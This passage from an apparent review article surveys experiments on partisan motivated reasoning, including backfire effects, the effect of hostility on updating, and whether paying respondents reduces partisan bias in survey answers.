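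In one of Coppock's examples, some participants read a Wall Street Journal article in which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, proposed a flat income tax of 14.5%. The participants were about 1,000 people from Mechanical Turk and a separate sample of policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists. Among those who had not read the article, Republicans favored a flat tax more than Democrats did, by just over one point on a seven-point scale in the first sample and about 2.5 points in the second. Reading the article raised support by between half a point and one point among Republicans and Democrats in both samples.

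Coppock separates a strong form of the claim, that information affects everyone identically, from a weak form, that it does not move people in opposite directions. He concedes that the strong form is easy to refute. In Guess and Coppock's own death penalty studies, for example, supporters' attitudes moved by 0.68 points but opponents' by only 0.22, a statistically significant difference. There is much less evidence against the weak form.

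Coppock also argues that backfire seems so common in everyday life because people often say that someone "rejected" an argument when they only know that the person disliked it. He imagines a progressive whose uncle argues at Thanksgiving dinner for a wall on the Mexican border. She is furious and likes him far less. She may even like the wall less because he supports it. But his talk of security threats might still make her slightly more supportive of other border spending.

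In *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, Bardolph and Coulson (2017) had 124 students read six arguments for a policy on one issue, six arguments against a policy on another, and three of each on a third. The students rated arguments they agreed with as better, but their opinions still moved toward one-sided arguments of either kind and, on average, did not change after the balanced set. Students with strong convictions moved no more than they did on issues they had read nothing about.

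The students may still have been biased. They gave higher ratings to arguments that fit their existing views, and the higher they rated an argument, the further they moved toward it. If the ratings influenced how far they moved, the arguments that fit their views had an advantage, though not one large enough to produce polarization.

Equal movement is also an imperfect sign that people weighed the evidence fairly. In the model Bartels used, a new opinion is an average of the old one and the signal, so a person who starts further from the signal should move more. Suppose Paul's article is a signal of 7 on the seven-point scale. A Democrat who goes from 3 to 3.75 has covered 19% of the distance, while a Republican who goes from 4.5 to 5.25 has covered 30%. If they were equally sure of their views beforehand, the Democrat gave the article less weight. But if the article is a piece of evidence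 for or against a claim, Bayes' rule requires equal shifts in log odds, and equal movement on the scale looks about right. Nobody knows which description fits an opinion article better.

These experiments also don't measure biases in what people choose to read or later remember, because the researchers choose the information and usually ask for opinions soon afterward. Even if the same evidence moves people on both sides in the same direction, their opinions can grow further apart when they mostly read their own side's arguments, as Taber and Lodge's most knowledgeable students did.

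### When party leaders disagree, and when the readers are politicians

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, found that arguments were about as persuasive when people were told that their party's leader opposed the message's position as when they were not. The study covered 4,531 Americans, 24 policy issues and 48 messages, and the leaders were Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The leaders' positions also influenced people, often more than the arguments did. People seemed to add the two pieces of information together. This matches the absence of an order effect in Little and Nunnari's first ballot-measure study, but Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested a wider range of issues.

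Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States and showed them established expert findings on policy debates. Officials in both parties moved toward the evidence whether or not it suited their side, even though having public positions to defend might be expected to make them harder to persuade. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran the analysis from Lee's published code and obtained nearly identical results. That rules out most calculation errors, but officials may still answer a survey more open-mindedly than they vote. These results don't support Little and Nunnari's suggestion that politicians may reason in a more biased way than voters, though Lee's officials were reading evidence and had no side to argue.

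If corrections work and arguments persuade both sides, something else must explain why false beliefs last so long. In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, Nyhan now attributes much of this to politicians and media outlets that keep repeating false claims and tying them to group identities. Because people hear these claims every day, a correction whose effect fades within weeks is not enough to counter them.

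### How much bad news it takes

Backfire might also depend on how much contrary evidence people see. Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010), in *The Affective Tipping Point*, proposed that voters defend a favorite candidate against a little bad news but revise their opinion when there is more. They tested this with a simulated presidential primary, using data from 189 adults in eastern Iowa.

Each participant chose a party and had 25 minutes to learn about four fictional candidates for its nomination. Headlines appeared briefly on a computer screen, as news does in a real campaign, and participants clicked on the ones they wanted to read. After about seven minutes, they rated the candidates from 0 to 100 in a poll. From then on, the computer altered the candidates' positions. The researchers had randomly assigned each participant to a group in which none, 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the available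 information was meant to clash with that person's own views. For example, a participant who supported abortion rights might learn that her favorite candidate opposed them.

The 40% and 80% groups came to like their favorite candidate less, while the other groups did not. Because participants did not all read the same items, and even an unaltered candidate sometimes disagreed with them, Redlawsk and colleagues also estimated how support changed with the share of unwelcome information people actually saw. Support rose until about 13% of the information was unwelcome, peaking 7 or 8 points above the level for a candidate with no unwelcome information. It then began to fall, dropping below that level only at about 28%.

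There is good evidence for the fall but not for the rise. The three groups with the least bad news did not differ significantly from one another, whether Redlawsk and colleagues grouped people by assignment or by what they had seen, and Guess and Coppock also describe the effects of small doses as indistinguishable from zero. Only 18 people encountered no unwelcome information, so the baseline from which support supposedly rose is uncertain. A rise would also count as backfire only if the disagreeable information itself had caused it, and someone who reads nine agreeable things about a candidate and one disagreeable thing has good reason to like the candidate more than before.

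Redlawsk and colleagues report other signs that participants were defending their favorite candidate. Participants spent about 10% longer reading unwelcome items, and those who saw a small amount of bad news recalled the most good things about their favorite. Reported anxiety and other bad feelings increased with the amount of bad news, then dropped in the group that saw the most. Fewer than one in five people in that group voted for their original favorite. The researchers believe that anxiety eventually makes people pay closer attention and update more accurately. They also mention a Bayesian alternative, in which a prior counts for less as information accumulates. That would explain why voters eventually abandoned their favorite, but not why their support would first have risen.

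The exact thresholds mean little outside the experiment, because these voters had known their favorite for seven minutes and did not have to consider defecting to another party. Redlawsk and colleagues expect a longtime supporter of a real politician to need far more bad news to reach them.

### Accepting the fact and keeping the attitude

People can also give up a false belief without changing the attitude it seemed to support. Nyhan and Reifler studied this with their former critics Wood and Porter in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020). During the 2016 election campaign, they showed people fact-checks of claims Donald Trump had made in his convention speech and a debate. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on what people thought of him.

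Martin Bisgaard, a Danish political scientist, describes one way this can happen in *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan-Motivated Reasoning* (2019). In four experiments, he gave people new facts about the economy. Partisans on both sides corrected their view of how the economy was doing, then disagreed about who was responsible. Supporters of the government credited it for good news and blamed bad news on something else, and opponents did the reverse. This may help explain Lebo and Cassino's finding that unemployment barely affected a president's approval within their own party.

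Selective blame can come from different priors, even when it looks like motivated reasoning. Suppose an outside shock has a 20% chance of occurring and always causes a recession. Without a shock, a good president never causes one, and a bad president causes one half the time. Two voters have no preference about whom to blame, but one is 80% sure that the president is good and the other is only 20% sure. If a recession occurs, the first voter should conclude that there is a 29% chance the president caused it, and the second that there is a 62% chance.

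This explanation requires the first voter to think less of the president, with confidence falling from 80% to 57%. It doesn't account for a supporter who accepts one bad figure after another, finds an excuse for each and never changes their opinion. A single fact-check is a weaker test, because Trump's supporters had many reasons for their choice, and a Bayesian who learned that he was wrong about one statistic might change their opinion too little for a survey to detect.

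Researchers therefore need to measure how much a fact matters to an attitude, and *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) reports two experiments that do this. The experimenters used large language models to ask people about an issue they cared about and to identify the belief they described as central to their position. They then had the models write a factual argument against either that belief or another relevant belief the person had not mentioned. A control group received neither argument.

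Both kinds of argument weakened the beliefs they targeted, and the effects were still there a week later. But arguments against the central belief changed people's attitudes more, and for longer. So fact-checks may often fail to change attitudes because they correct beliefs that those attitudes didn't depend on.

The result counts against a strong version of Lodge and Taber's theory. If people's stated reasons only justified a feeling they already had, refuting those reasons should have barely changed their attitudes. The experiments are consistent with a weaker version, in which feelings and reasons both contribute, because attitudes can shift when a central belief weakens and still shift less than they should. To calculate how far they should shift, a researcher would need to know how much of each person's attitude depended on that belief.

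## Whether hostility and anger make updating biased

Guess and Coppock suspected that backfire might still occur where opponents routinely insult each other. Lodge and Taber's theory also implies that stronger feelings make updating more biased. Researchers can test this by provoking hostility in a randomly chosen group of people before they read evidence. On average, the hostile and calm groups will start with the same beliefs and trust in sources, so those can't explain a difference in how the groups update.

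The researcher also has to randomize the evidence, because hostility might change people's opinions even if they read no evidence. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, points out that earlier experiments had usually randomized either hostility or evidence, but not both. Kim's two experiments, with 6,020 Americans in all, tested how people respond to evidence with and without induced hostility. Both concerned the Affordable Care Act (ACA), the 2010 health care law also known as Obamacare.

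### Evidence about health costs, without hostility

The articles in these experiments dealt only with whether the law was speeding up or slowing the growth of health care costs, an issue Democrats and Republicans considered about equally important. Kim wanted to avoid a problem with some of Taber and Lodge's material. One of their arguments against gun control called the number of small children killed in handgun accidents "minuscule". A supporter of gun control might reject that argument because she values children's lives so much, without wanting to defend her position.

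In the first experiment, in 2016, 1,514 people from Mechanical Turk read an article for or against the law, or an unrelated one. Some of the articles on the law used strong evidence, mostly national figures showing clear differences. Others used weaker evidence, with smaller differences, local figures or statistics of doubtful relevance. Kim then measured support for the law and beliefs about its effect on costs. Both scales ran from 0 to 1, and a "point" below means 0.01.

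Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the evidence. All eight estimated effects of uncongenial articles were statistically significant, as were five of the eight for congenial articles. On average, the articles narrowed the partisan gap in support for the law by about 4 points.

Kim found no sign that weak evidence leaves more room for bias. Kunda's account suggests it should, since people can find fault with it more easily. In Kim's study, strong articles moved people further than weak ones, but the weak ones did not push the parties apart. People's attitudes also changed along with their beliefs about costs. Support for the law shifted, as did approval of how Obama was handling health care, but approval of his overall performance as president did not.

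### Whether partisans forget unwelcome facts

People could also update fairly at first and then forget what they did not want to hear. In 2014, Bartels reported something like this. A campaign advertisement for Obama made supporters of both Obama and his opponent, Mitt Romney, more likely to say they would vote for Obama, but the effect wore off only among Romney's supporters.

Kim looked for the same pattern by surveying 899 of the participants again after about 80 days and 850 after about 160 days. The effects of the articles had mostly disappeared, and the effects of uncongenial articles had not faded faster than those of congenial ones. Participants also remembered uncongenial statistics about as well as congenial ones.

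This is a weak test of biased forgetting, because little was left to forget by the first follow-up. If unwelcome information had faded within a week and welcome information within a month, Kim would have seen the same result. Another experiment, about which party would manage the economy better, included a follow-up after only ten days and again found no bias. But all its information favored the Democrats, so it could compare how people forget welcome and unwelcome information only by comparing Democrats with Republicans, who may differ in other ways.

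### Making partisans hostile first

The second experiment, in August 2018, had 4,506 participants. Partisans first wrote about either why they were dissatisfied with their own party or why they preferred it and disliked the other one. Participants then read an article for or against the ACA, or one about the Greek debt crisis. Half of the ACA articles were civil, and the rest made the same case but added insults, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

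Kim's calm group did the self-critical task and read a civil article. Everyone else who read about the ACA did the hostile writing task, read an insulting article, or both. The table shows how far the articles moved support for the law in the direction they argued for, and how they changed the gap between the parties.

| | Calm | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of congenial articles | 4 points | 7 points |
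| Effect of uncongenial articles | 6 points | 3 points |
| Change in the gap between the parties | −2 points | +5 points |

Hostility made people respond more to congenial articles and less to uncongenial ones, and both changes were statistically significant. The articles brought the parties slightly closer together in the calm group but pushed them apart in the hostile groups. These effects differed by an average of 7 points, with a standard error of 2.

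The parties diverged because people in the hostile groups updated asymmetrically. On average, they moved 3 points toward uncongenial evidence and further toward congenial evidence. Because they moved toward both, this was not attitude polarization in the strict sense.

### The comparison with Bayesians

Bullock showed that a widening gap does not prove bias, so Kim also simulated how unbiased Bayesians would respond to uncongenial information. Participants in calm conditions behaved much like the simulated Bayesians, but those in hostile conditions did not.

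The averaging model that Bartels used helps explain why the calm results look Bayesian. Suppose support for the law averages 75 out of 100 among Democrats and 25 among Republicans, and everyone treats a favorable article as a signal of 100 and gives it a tenth of the weight. Democrats then rise by 2.5 points and Republicans, who find the article uncongenial, rise by 7.5, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 45. Calm participants showed this pattern, while hostile ones showed the reverse.

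Nobody knows how much weight an article about health costs deserves, so the close match shows only that the calm participants could have been updating as Bayesians.

Random assignment provides better evidence because it does not require knowing how much weight the evidence deserves. The writing task gave participants no new information, so a perfect Bayesian would respond to a civil article in the same way after either task. But a civil article in favor of the ACA raised Republicans' support for it by 6 points after the self-critical task and had no effect on them after the hostile task.

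The hostile task alone did not change people's stated views of the ACA, which were much the same after either task among those who read about Greece. So the hostility seems to have affected how people handled new information, not just their prior beliefs. Little's argument allows for an experiment to detect this kind of effect.

### Attacking the position people care about most

Kim's participants may not have cared much about the growth of health costs. A defender of Lodge and Taber could say the same about participants in most of the experiments that failed to find backfire, since an issue can be prominent in the news without mattering to a particular person. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) therefore asked people to name an issue they cared deeply about and state their position. The language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments tailored to each answer.

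Yamil Velez trained at Stony Brook, where Lodge and Taber developed their theory. Later research on misinformation kept finding that people moved toward the evidence, and Velez writes in *The Fairest Test* that this research felt like "a betrayal of the Stony Brook model". The new experiments were meant to give that model the most generous test possible.

The five experiments each had roughly 1,300 to 2,100 participants. In the first two, people read four one-sentence arguments for their position, four against it, or two of each, and wrote down their thoughts. In the other three, they read either a paragraph attacking their position or an unrelated text.

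| Experiment | Arguments against the person's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short and neutral | No change in agreement with the position; certainty fell by 0.9 points out of 100 in one of four comparisons |
| 2 | Short and neutral | No change in agreement; certainty fell by up to 0.18 points on a nine-point scale |
| 3 | Passionate but civil | Agreement fell by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale; no change in certainty |
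| 4 | Vitriolic | Willingness to defend the position rose by 0.19 points, and willingness to bear costs for it by 0.18, both on seven-point scales |
| 5 | Civil | Willingness to defend the position fell by 0.22; no significant change in willingness to bear costs (+0.09) |
| 5 | Vitriolic | No significant change in willingness to defend the position (−0.02); willingness to bear costs rose by 0.20 |

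The first three experiments are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Lodge and Taber's theory. Participants had chosen positions they felt strongly about, and some were told to judge the arguments by their own beliefs and not to worry about accuracy. They did resist opposing arguments. In the first experiment, 25% of the comments on opposing arguments were dismissive, compared with 9% of those on supporting arguments. In the second, people rated arguments on their own side as stronger. Taber and Lodge expected these reactions to lead to polarization, but in these experiments they did not. In the third experiment, the people who knew most about politics moved furthest toward the opposing argument, whereas Taber and Lodge had found the most bias among such people.

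Many participants could not have become more extreme on the scales in these experiments. In the first experiment, average certainty was already 97 out of 100 before they read anything. Velez and Liu therefore introduced two new measures for the last two experiments. One measured whether people would defend their position in settings such as a public interview or a campus speech, and the other measured whether they would make personal sacrifices for it.

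The new outcome measures solved the problem with the scales but made the experiments harder to compare. Someone who has just read that their view is "absolutely absurd" may be more eager to fight for it without being more certain that it is right. The fourth experiment changed both the tone of the arguments and the outcome measures, so it cannot show which change produced the new result.

The fifth experiment is more informative because it used the new measures for both civil and vitriolic arguments. Vitriolic arguments left people 0.20 points more willing to defend their position than civil ones did, a difference of a little over two standard errors if the groups were of similar size. The difference in willingness to bear costs was 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Willingness to defend a position rose after a vitriolic argument in the fourth experiment, but not in the fifth.

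There is fairly good evidence that vitriol cancels the moderating effect of an argument, and weaker evidence that it makes people more extreme. Velez and Liu call this shift toward the extreme attitude polarization, but it is closer to backfire because each person saw only arguments against their own side.

### Distrust of people who insult you

A cold account can explain the effects of insults. A writer who calls opponents idiots may seem careless or dishonest, which gives readers reason to give that writer's claims less weight. That would explain why a vitriolic argument fails to persuade.

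Distrust can even make a Bayesian more confident in the position under attack. Suppose someone is 80% sure of a position and thinks critics would use insults 50% of the time if the position is right, because they lack good arguments, but only 20% of the time if it is wrong. An insult then has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 in favor of the position, and the person's confidence should rise to about 91%. But the harsh paragraphs contained arguments as well as abuse, so a fair reader should weigh both.

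Kim's results are harder to explain this way. If insults simply made a source less credible, they should have weakened congenial articles too, but congenial articles generally had more effect in hostile conditions. Distrust of an insulting writer also cannot explain why Republicans ignored a civil article after the hostile writing task.

A different cold explanation is still possible. People who have just listed what they dislike about the Democrats have those complaints fresh in mind when they read an article defending a Democratic law. They may recall that Democrats have misled them before, and so trust the article less. A Bayesian with perfect memory would already have taken this into account, but real people use whatever comes to mind. Kim's experiment is therefore better evidence against perfect Bayesian updating than against every cold account.

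The cartoon faces in Erisen, Lodge and Taber's experiment avoided this problem, because a smile does not remind people of a party's record. But that experiment did not test how people weigh evidence. A cleaner test would combine the two designs by making people angry about something unrelated to politics and then giving them political evidence.

It is also unclear which feeling mattered. The hostile task asked people what they liked about their own party as well as what they disliked about the other, so it may have worked through loyalty more than anger. Velez and Liu suggest another mechanism for their own results, in which people answer aggression with aggression and become more entrenched as the conflict escalates. Their new measures would pick this up because they cover what people would do for their position. Things other than hostility can also bias people's reading. Little and Nunnari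 produced an effect just by giving people a side to argue.

### How much this matters outside surveys

The hostile writing task widened the gap between how warmly people rated the two parties by 6 or 7 degrees on a 100-degree scale, about half as much as that gap grew in the United States over three decades. If such a small change can reverse which evidence people respond to more, everyday hostility might have a large effect on how people update their beliefs.

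But Kim compared hostile partisans with people who had just criticized their own party, which few partisans do before reading the news. Kim didn't include a group that skipped the writing task, because adding one would have made every group smaller. Some of the 7-point difference may therefore come from self-criticism making people unusually open-minded. The first experiment is somewhat reassuring because its participants did no writing task and responded much like the calm group, but it took place two years earlier, under a different president.

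Nobody knows how long the bias lasts. Kim's second experiment had no follow-up, and Velez and Liu measured their outcomes in the same survey that presented the arguments. If the extra divergence fades as quickly as the effects in Kim's first experiment did, a single hostile article will do little lasting harm, though the divergence might never have time to fade in people who encounter hostility every day. Both findings need independent replication, and Kim's needs testing on issues other than health care.

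Researchers also disagree about how typical these conditions are. In a 2017 dissertation, Kim presented three experiments in support of a Bayesian model and blamed citizens' poor decisions mainly on a lack of balanced information. In the later article, Kim puts more of the blame on political leaders and hostile media. Kim now argues that ordinary survey experiments, which present evidence politely, may overstate how well it persuades people in real life. In *The Fairest Test*, Velez instead describes resistance to vicious attacks as a "corner case" and thinks people may follow the evidence under ordinary conditions.

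In a 2018 experiment, Christopher Bail and colleagues exposed partisans to opposing views on Twitter and found that they became more partisan. Kim suggests that the toxic tone of political discussion on Twitter may have been responsible. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the tone, so it cannot separate the effect of hostility from that of the opposing views.

A British scandal shows that partisans can respond to bad news about their own side even in a heated atmosphere. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, studied the unexpected release of a video about "Partygate", the gatherings held in government offices during Covid lockdowns. The video came out during a nationally representative survey, so Onishi could compare people interviewed before and after its release. Even the governing party's supporters rated the government's performance lower afterward.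 Onishi argues that partisans have little room for motivated reasoning when there is clear evidence of serious misconduct and it is clear which party is responsible.

The two findings are compatible. Kim's participants had been thinking about what they disliked in the other party, while many people who saw the Partygate video were presumably angry at the government. Anger at one's own side may make bad news about it easier to accept.

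## Whether partisans believe the answers they give

During the dispute over the size of the crowd at Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Schaffner and Luks showed Americans two photographs and asked which had more people in it. One showed the crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration and the other showed the much smaller crowd at Trump's, but respondents were not told which was which. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the wrong photograph, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton voters. Bullock and Lenz (2019) point out in their review, *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, that nobody has to search their memory to answer this question. If 2% is the rate of careless mistakes, roughly one Trump voter in eight saw the right answer and gave the wrong one.

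Expressive responding, or "cheerleading", is giving a survey answer that supports one's party but that one does not believe. Most evidence of partisan bias comes from surveys in which a wrong answer has no consequences for the respondent. If people do not mean their answers, there may be no biased belief for either the hot or the cold account to explain.

Expressive responding can also distort measures of updating. Someone who always gives the party's answer will seem to ignore both good and bad news, which makes people look slow to learn but not one-sided. But if unwelcome news prompts people to give the party's answer, the result will look like asymmetric updating or even backfire. Schaffner and Roche found that Republicans became more likely to say unemployment had risen just after the October 2012 announcement that it had fallen, and Bullock and Lenz suspect that this was expressive responding.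 Schaffner and Roche took slow answers as a sign of motivated reasoning, but people could also have been slow because they were deciding whether to admit what they knew.

### Paying for correct answers

To detect expressive responding, researchers pay a randomly chosen group for each correct answer. A Republican in this group who knows that unemployment fell under Obama, but likes to say that it rose, gives up the payment by saying so. If the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers is smaller in the paid group, some of the gap in the unpaid group did not come from firm beliefs.

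Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, ran two nationally representative surveys, in 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president. Each survey asked five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of gas, with time limits to discourage people from looking up the answers. Some respondents received $1 per correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. The researchers measured bias as the difference between errors that suited a person's party and errors that suited the other party.

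| | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that suited the person's party | 39.6% | 34.8% |
| Correct answers | 32.3% | 36.5% |
| Errors that suited the other party | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Bias, in percentage points | 11.5 | 6.1 |

Payment removed almost half the bias. The estimate is imprecise, at 5.4 points with a standard error of 2.6. But Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found something similar the same year in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. They asked about the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, put the answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared the average Democrat with the average Republican. According to Bullock and Lenz, lottery tickets worth about 17 cents per correct answer cut the gap from 12 points to 5. In a second experiment, cash payments of 10 cents to $1 cut it from 15 points to 6. When the payment was the full dollar, the gap fell by 80%.

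Bullock and colleagues also paid some people a smaller amount for saying they did not know. If a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 33 cents, a person who wants the money should guess only when the guess has more than about a one-in-three chance of being right. People chose "don't know" for 15% of their answers when it was available but earned nothing, and for 46% when it earned something. At the highest payments, the partisan gap disappeared.

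Much of the gap in unpaid surveys therefore seems to come from people who have little idea of the answer and choose one that flatters their side. Guessing this way is different from hiding a known answer, but both make partisans look more misinformed than they are.

### What else payment might change

Payment may also make people think harder. Suppose a Democrat who does not know the unemployment rate assumes it must be high because a Republican is president. An offer of two dollars might prompt her to question that assumption. Her original answer would have been sincere but lazy. Bullock and Lenz conclude that payment experiments cannot distinguish cheerleading from this kind of shortcut.

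Instead of paying some respondents in the 2008 survey, Prior and colleagues showed them an on-screen appeal to answer as accurately as they could. The appeal reduced bias from 9.9 points to 3.4, about as much as $2 did, but raised correct answers by only 0.2 points. Errors that suited a person's own party fell by 3.4 points, while errors that suited the other party rose by 3.2. If these respondents had been hiding the truth, they should have given more correct answers. They seem to have guessed more evenly or overcorrected for their own bias. In 2004, however, the $1 payment raised correct answers by 5.7 points, so some people evidently knew the answer or could work it out.

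Paid respondents might instead give the answers they think the researchers consider correct. If they assume that professors want liberal answers, payment should narrow the partisan gap most on questions whose correct answers favor Democrats. But Bullock and colleagues found that payment narrowed the gap by 12 points when the correct answer favored Republicans and by 7 when it favored Democrats.

That test does not rule out a subtler version of the problem. A Republican who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures may still know the official number, and would have good reason to report it for $2. Payment would then make her seem to believe a figure she distrusts, and the experiment would exaggerate how much partisans agree.

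Adam Berinsky used a different kind of reward to study the rumor that Obama is a Muslim. He let some people finish a survey five minutes early if they rejected the rumor, and 42% of Republicans still endorsed it, compared with 44% of those without this incentive, although five minutes may be too small a reward to make everyone candid. He also ran a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they believe but not which ones. Only some lists include the rumor, so the difference between the average counts shows what share of people believe it. By this method, 37% of Republicans did. Even the larger gap, between 44% and 37%, suggests that about five-sixths of the Republicans who endorsed the rumor believed it.

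### Reporting a result and believing it

Expressive responding may also have inflated the partisan errors in Kahan's gun-ban experiment. Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, showed people the same table of cities. Once participants could no longer see the table, the researchers offered some of them ten cents for correctly reporting which result it supported. The offer came too late to affect how people read the table, so any effect had to come from how they answered. These are the results for the 1,290 participants in the first two studies who had passed a numeracy test and held a view on the issue:

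| Correct answers | Unwelcome result | Welcome result | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of concealed carry, unpaid | 41.0% | 55.5% | 14.4 |
| Opponents, paid | 57.0% | 53.1% | −3.9 |
| Supporters of concealed carry, unpaid | 42.6% | 54.6% | 12.0 |
| Supporters, paid | 40.1% | 54.0% | 13.9 |

A ten-cent payment eliminated the bias among opponents of carrying concealed guns but did not change it among supporters. The same pattern appeared in a third study with a broader sample, where payment raised opponents' correct answers about an unwelcome result from 25.6% to 32.5%, just short of significance, and left supporters' answers unchanged. Khanna and Sood suggest that supporters may feel more strongly about the issue. But the samples are too small to establish that the two sides differ. In the first two studies, the effect of payment on the gap differed between the two sides by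 20 points, with a standard error of about 12.

Some unpaid participants may have answered incorrectly to protest data they thought were wrong, whereas payment makes it clear that the question is only about what the table shows. Many of the other incorrect answers were probably guesses, since only 10% of unpaid participants in the third study were both wrong and certain that they were right.

Participants in the first two studies also rated how convincing and well done the research was, on a scale from 0 to 10. Unpaid participants rated it only 0.08 points higher when they liked the result, but for paid participants the difference was 0.42. Khanna and Sood describe bias as having a "whack-a-mole nature", meaning that people who have to report an unwelcome result rate the study lower instead. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The gap among paid participants is significant by a one-tailed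 test, but the increase from 0.08 to 0.42 could easily be due to chance. Like other gaps in credibility ratings, this one also does not prove a motive. The ratings do show that someone can report a finding accurately for money without believing it.

### Claims that nobody has heard before

Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, studied claims people had never encountered, unlike the unemployment rate, which they may have heard on the news. They summarized 20 politically charged findings from academic journals, each in the length of a tweet, and altered half of the summaries to contradict the research. In three experiments, 1,344 American liberals and conservatives judged which summaries were true.

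In the first experiment, paid participants gained ten cents for each correct judgment and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In the second, the amount was $1.50. The table compares these results with those for published facts. For the new claims, the gap is how much more often people accepted a message that suited their ideology than one that did not.

| | Unpaid gap, in points | Paid gap, in points | Share removed |
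|---|---|---|---|
| Economic facts (Prior and colleagues) | 11.5 | 6.1 | 47% |
| Economy and wars, lottery (Bullock and colleagues) | 12 | 5 | 56% |
| Economy and wars, cash (Bullock and colleagues) | 15 | 6 | 60% |
| New claims, true, 10 cents (Stein and colleagues) | 28.2 | 19.3 | 32% |
| New claims, false, 10 cents (Stein and colleagues) | 25.9 | 16.6 | 36% |
| New claims, true, $1.50 (Stein and colleagues) | 30.1 | 25.7 | 14% |
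| New claims, false, $1.50 (Stein and colleagues) | 31.2 | 22.3 | 29% |

Payment removed a much smaller share of the bias for new claims, largely because the gaps on those claims were about twice as wide without payment. In every row, it removed between 4 and 9 points. The researchers measured these gaps in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but the amount of cheerleading and careless guessing may be similar for both kinds of claim, with much more sincere disagreement about the new ones.

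The third experiment tested whether people relied on their ideology only when they could not otherwise decide if a message was true. Participants could call any message false at no risk. In the strictest version, calling a message true earned 50 cents if it was true and cost $1.50 if it was not, which is a good bet only for someone more than 75% sure. These payments reduced bias by only 39% for true messages and 44% for false ones. Stein and colleagues infer that many participants were confident in their judgments. This seems right, although some may not have worked out the odds.

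However, partisans can give sincere answers without motivated reasoning. A conservative who has read for years that a certain policy fails has reason to expect a new study to find the same, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have had beliefs about related claims. Their experiments show that cheerleading explains only a minority of the bias, but cannot show whether the rest comes from wishes or prior beliefs. *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020) describes another study, which concluded that partisans' factual disagreements are mostly genuine.

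### Why familiarity might matter

The simplest explanation for the difference is that payment can only bring out information people already have. A Republican may remember hearing that unemployment fell, but nobody remembers the result of an obscure journal article, so people have to judge it by their general view of the world. In support of this, Prior and colleagues found that payment and the appeal reduced bias among people who knew a lot about politics but not among those who knew little. The knowledgeable were more biased without payment or the appeal, as in much of Taber and Lodge's work, but that relationship disappeared with them.

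If paid respondents are reporting the official answer, we would expect the same difference, because people can often guess the official line on a familiar subject but not on a new one. Familiarity also cannot be the whole explanation. Fewer than 3% of Prior and colleagues' respondents could estimate the poverty rate to within a percentage point, so even published facts can be unknown to most people. The rumor about Obama's religion was very familiar, yet incentives barely affected answers about it.

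The wording of a question may also matter. Farjam and Bravo (2024), in *Do you really believe that?*, asked 902 Americans about either global warming or how states' racial composition relates to their homicide rates. Participants first said how much they agreed with a general statement, such as that US temperatures had "increased drastically" over the past 100 years. They then estimated an official figure, such as the change in a particular state's average temperature since the 1950s, for a bonus of up to $2. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the statement on warming, but their estimates of the temperature change did not differ significantly. On race and crime, they disagreed about both the statement and the figure.

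This is weak evidence about the effect of payment, because everyone answered the unpaid question before the paid one, and the questions were different. Two people who agree that a state has warmed by 2°F can sincerely disagree about whether that is drastic. The result for warming may therefore reflect vague survey questions more than insincere answers.

### How much to discount

For published economic statistics, it is reasonable to discount about half of the partisan gap in an unpaid survey. The discount should be larger when estimating how many people confidently believe something false, since the gap can vanish when respondents are paid for answering "don't know". The 1988 survey that Bartels used was unpaid, and its gaps on inflation and unemployment were unusually wide. Gaurav Sood found an average gap of 15 points across similar questions from 1988 to 2008. It is unknown whether payment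 would also halve a 40-point gap.

The discount should be smaller for unfamiliar claims, roughly a fifth to two-fifths, and smaller still for rumors like the one about Obama's religion. Hill and Thaler already paid participants for accurate answers, so the results of their experiments need little or no discount.

Researchers can't pay people for correct ratings of arguments or politicians, because such ratings have no correct answer. Huber and Yair instead let people send a partisan message before judging how attractive political candidates were. Partisan differences in the judgments shrank, so ratings probably include some cheerleading too, but there is no general estimate of how much.

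People's behavior also suggests that sincerity varies by subject. Gerber and Huber reported that consumer spending rose after elections in places that had supported the winner, as it should if partisans believe their own economic forecasts. McGrath later traced most of that result to one state in one year. But partisans do seem to act on what they say about health. For example, parents appear to vaccinate their children at higher rates when their own party holds the presidency.

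Bullock and colleagues thought their results should ease worries about whether voters can hold politicians to account. Econlib (2013) objected that elections resemble the unpaid survey, because a single vote almost never decides the outcome. In an experiment by Robbett and Matthews that supports this objection, groups voted on the answers to factual questions, and everyone was rewarded if the group was right. Partisan gaps were much smaller when one person's vote would settle the answer than when it probably would not. Prior and colleagues argue, however, that voters can still use an inconvenient fact they would not admit to an interviewer. Unpaid answers may sometimes predict how partisans vote better than paid answers do, even though paid answers are the better measure of what they know.

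## Formal models of voters with motivated beliefs

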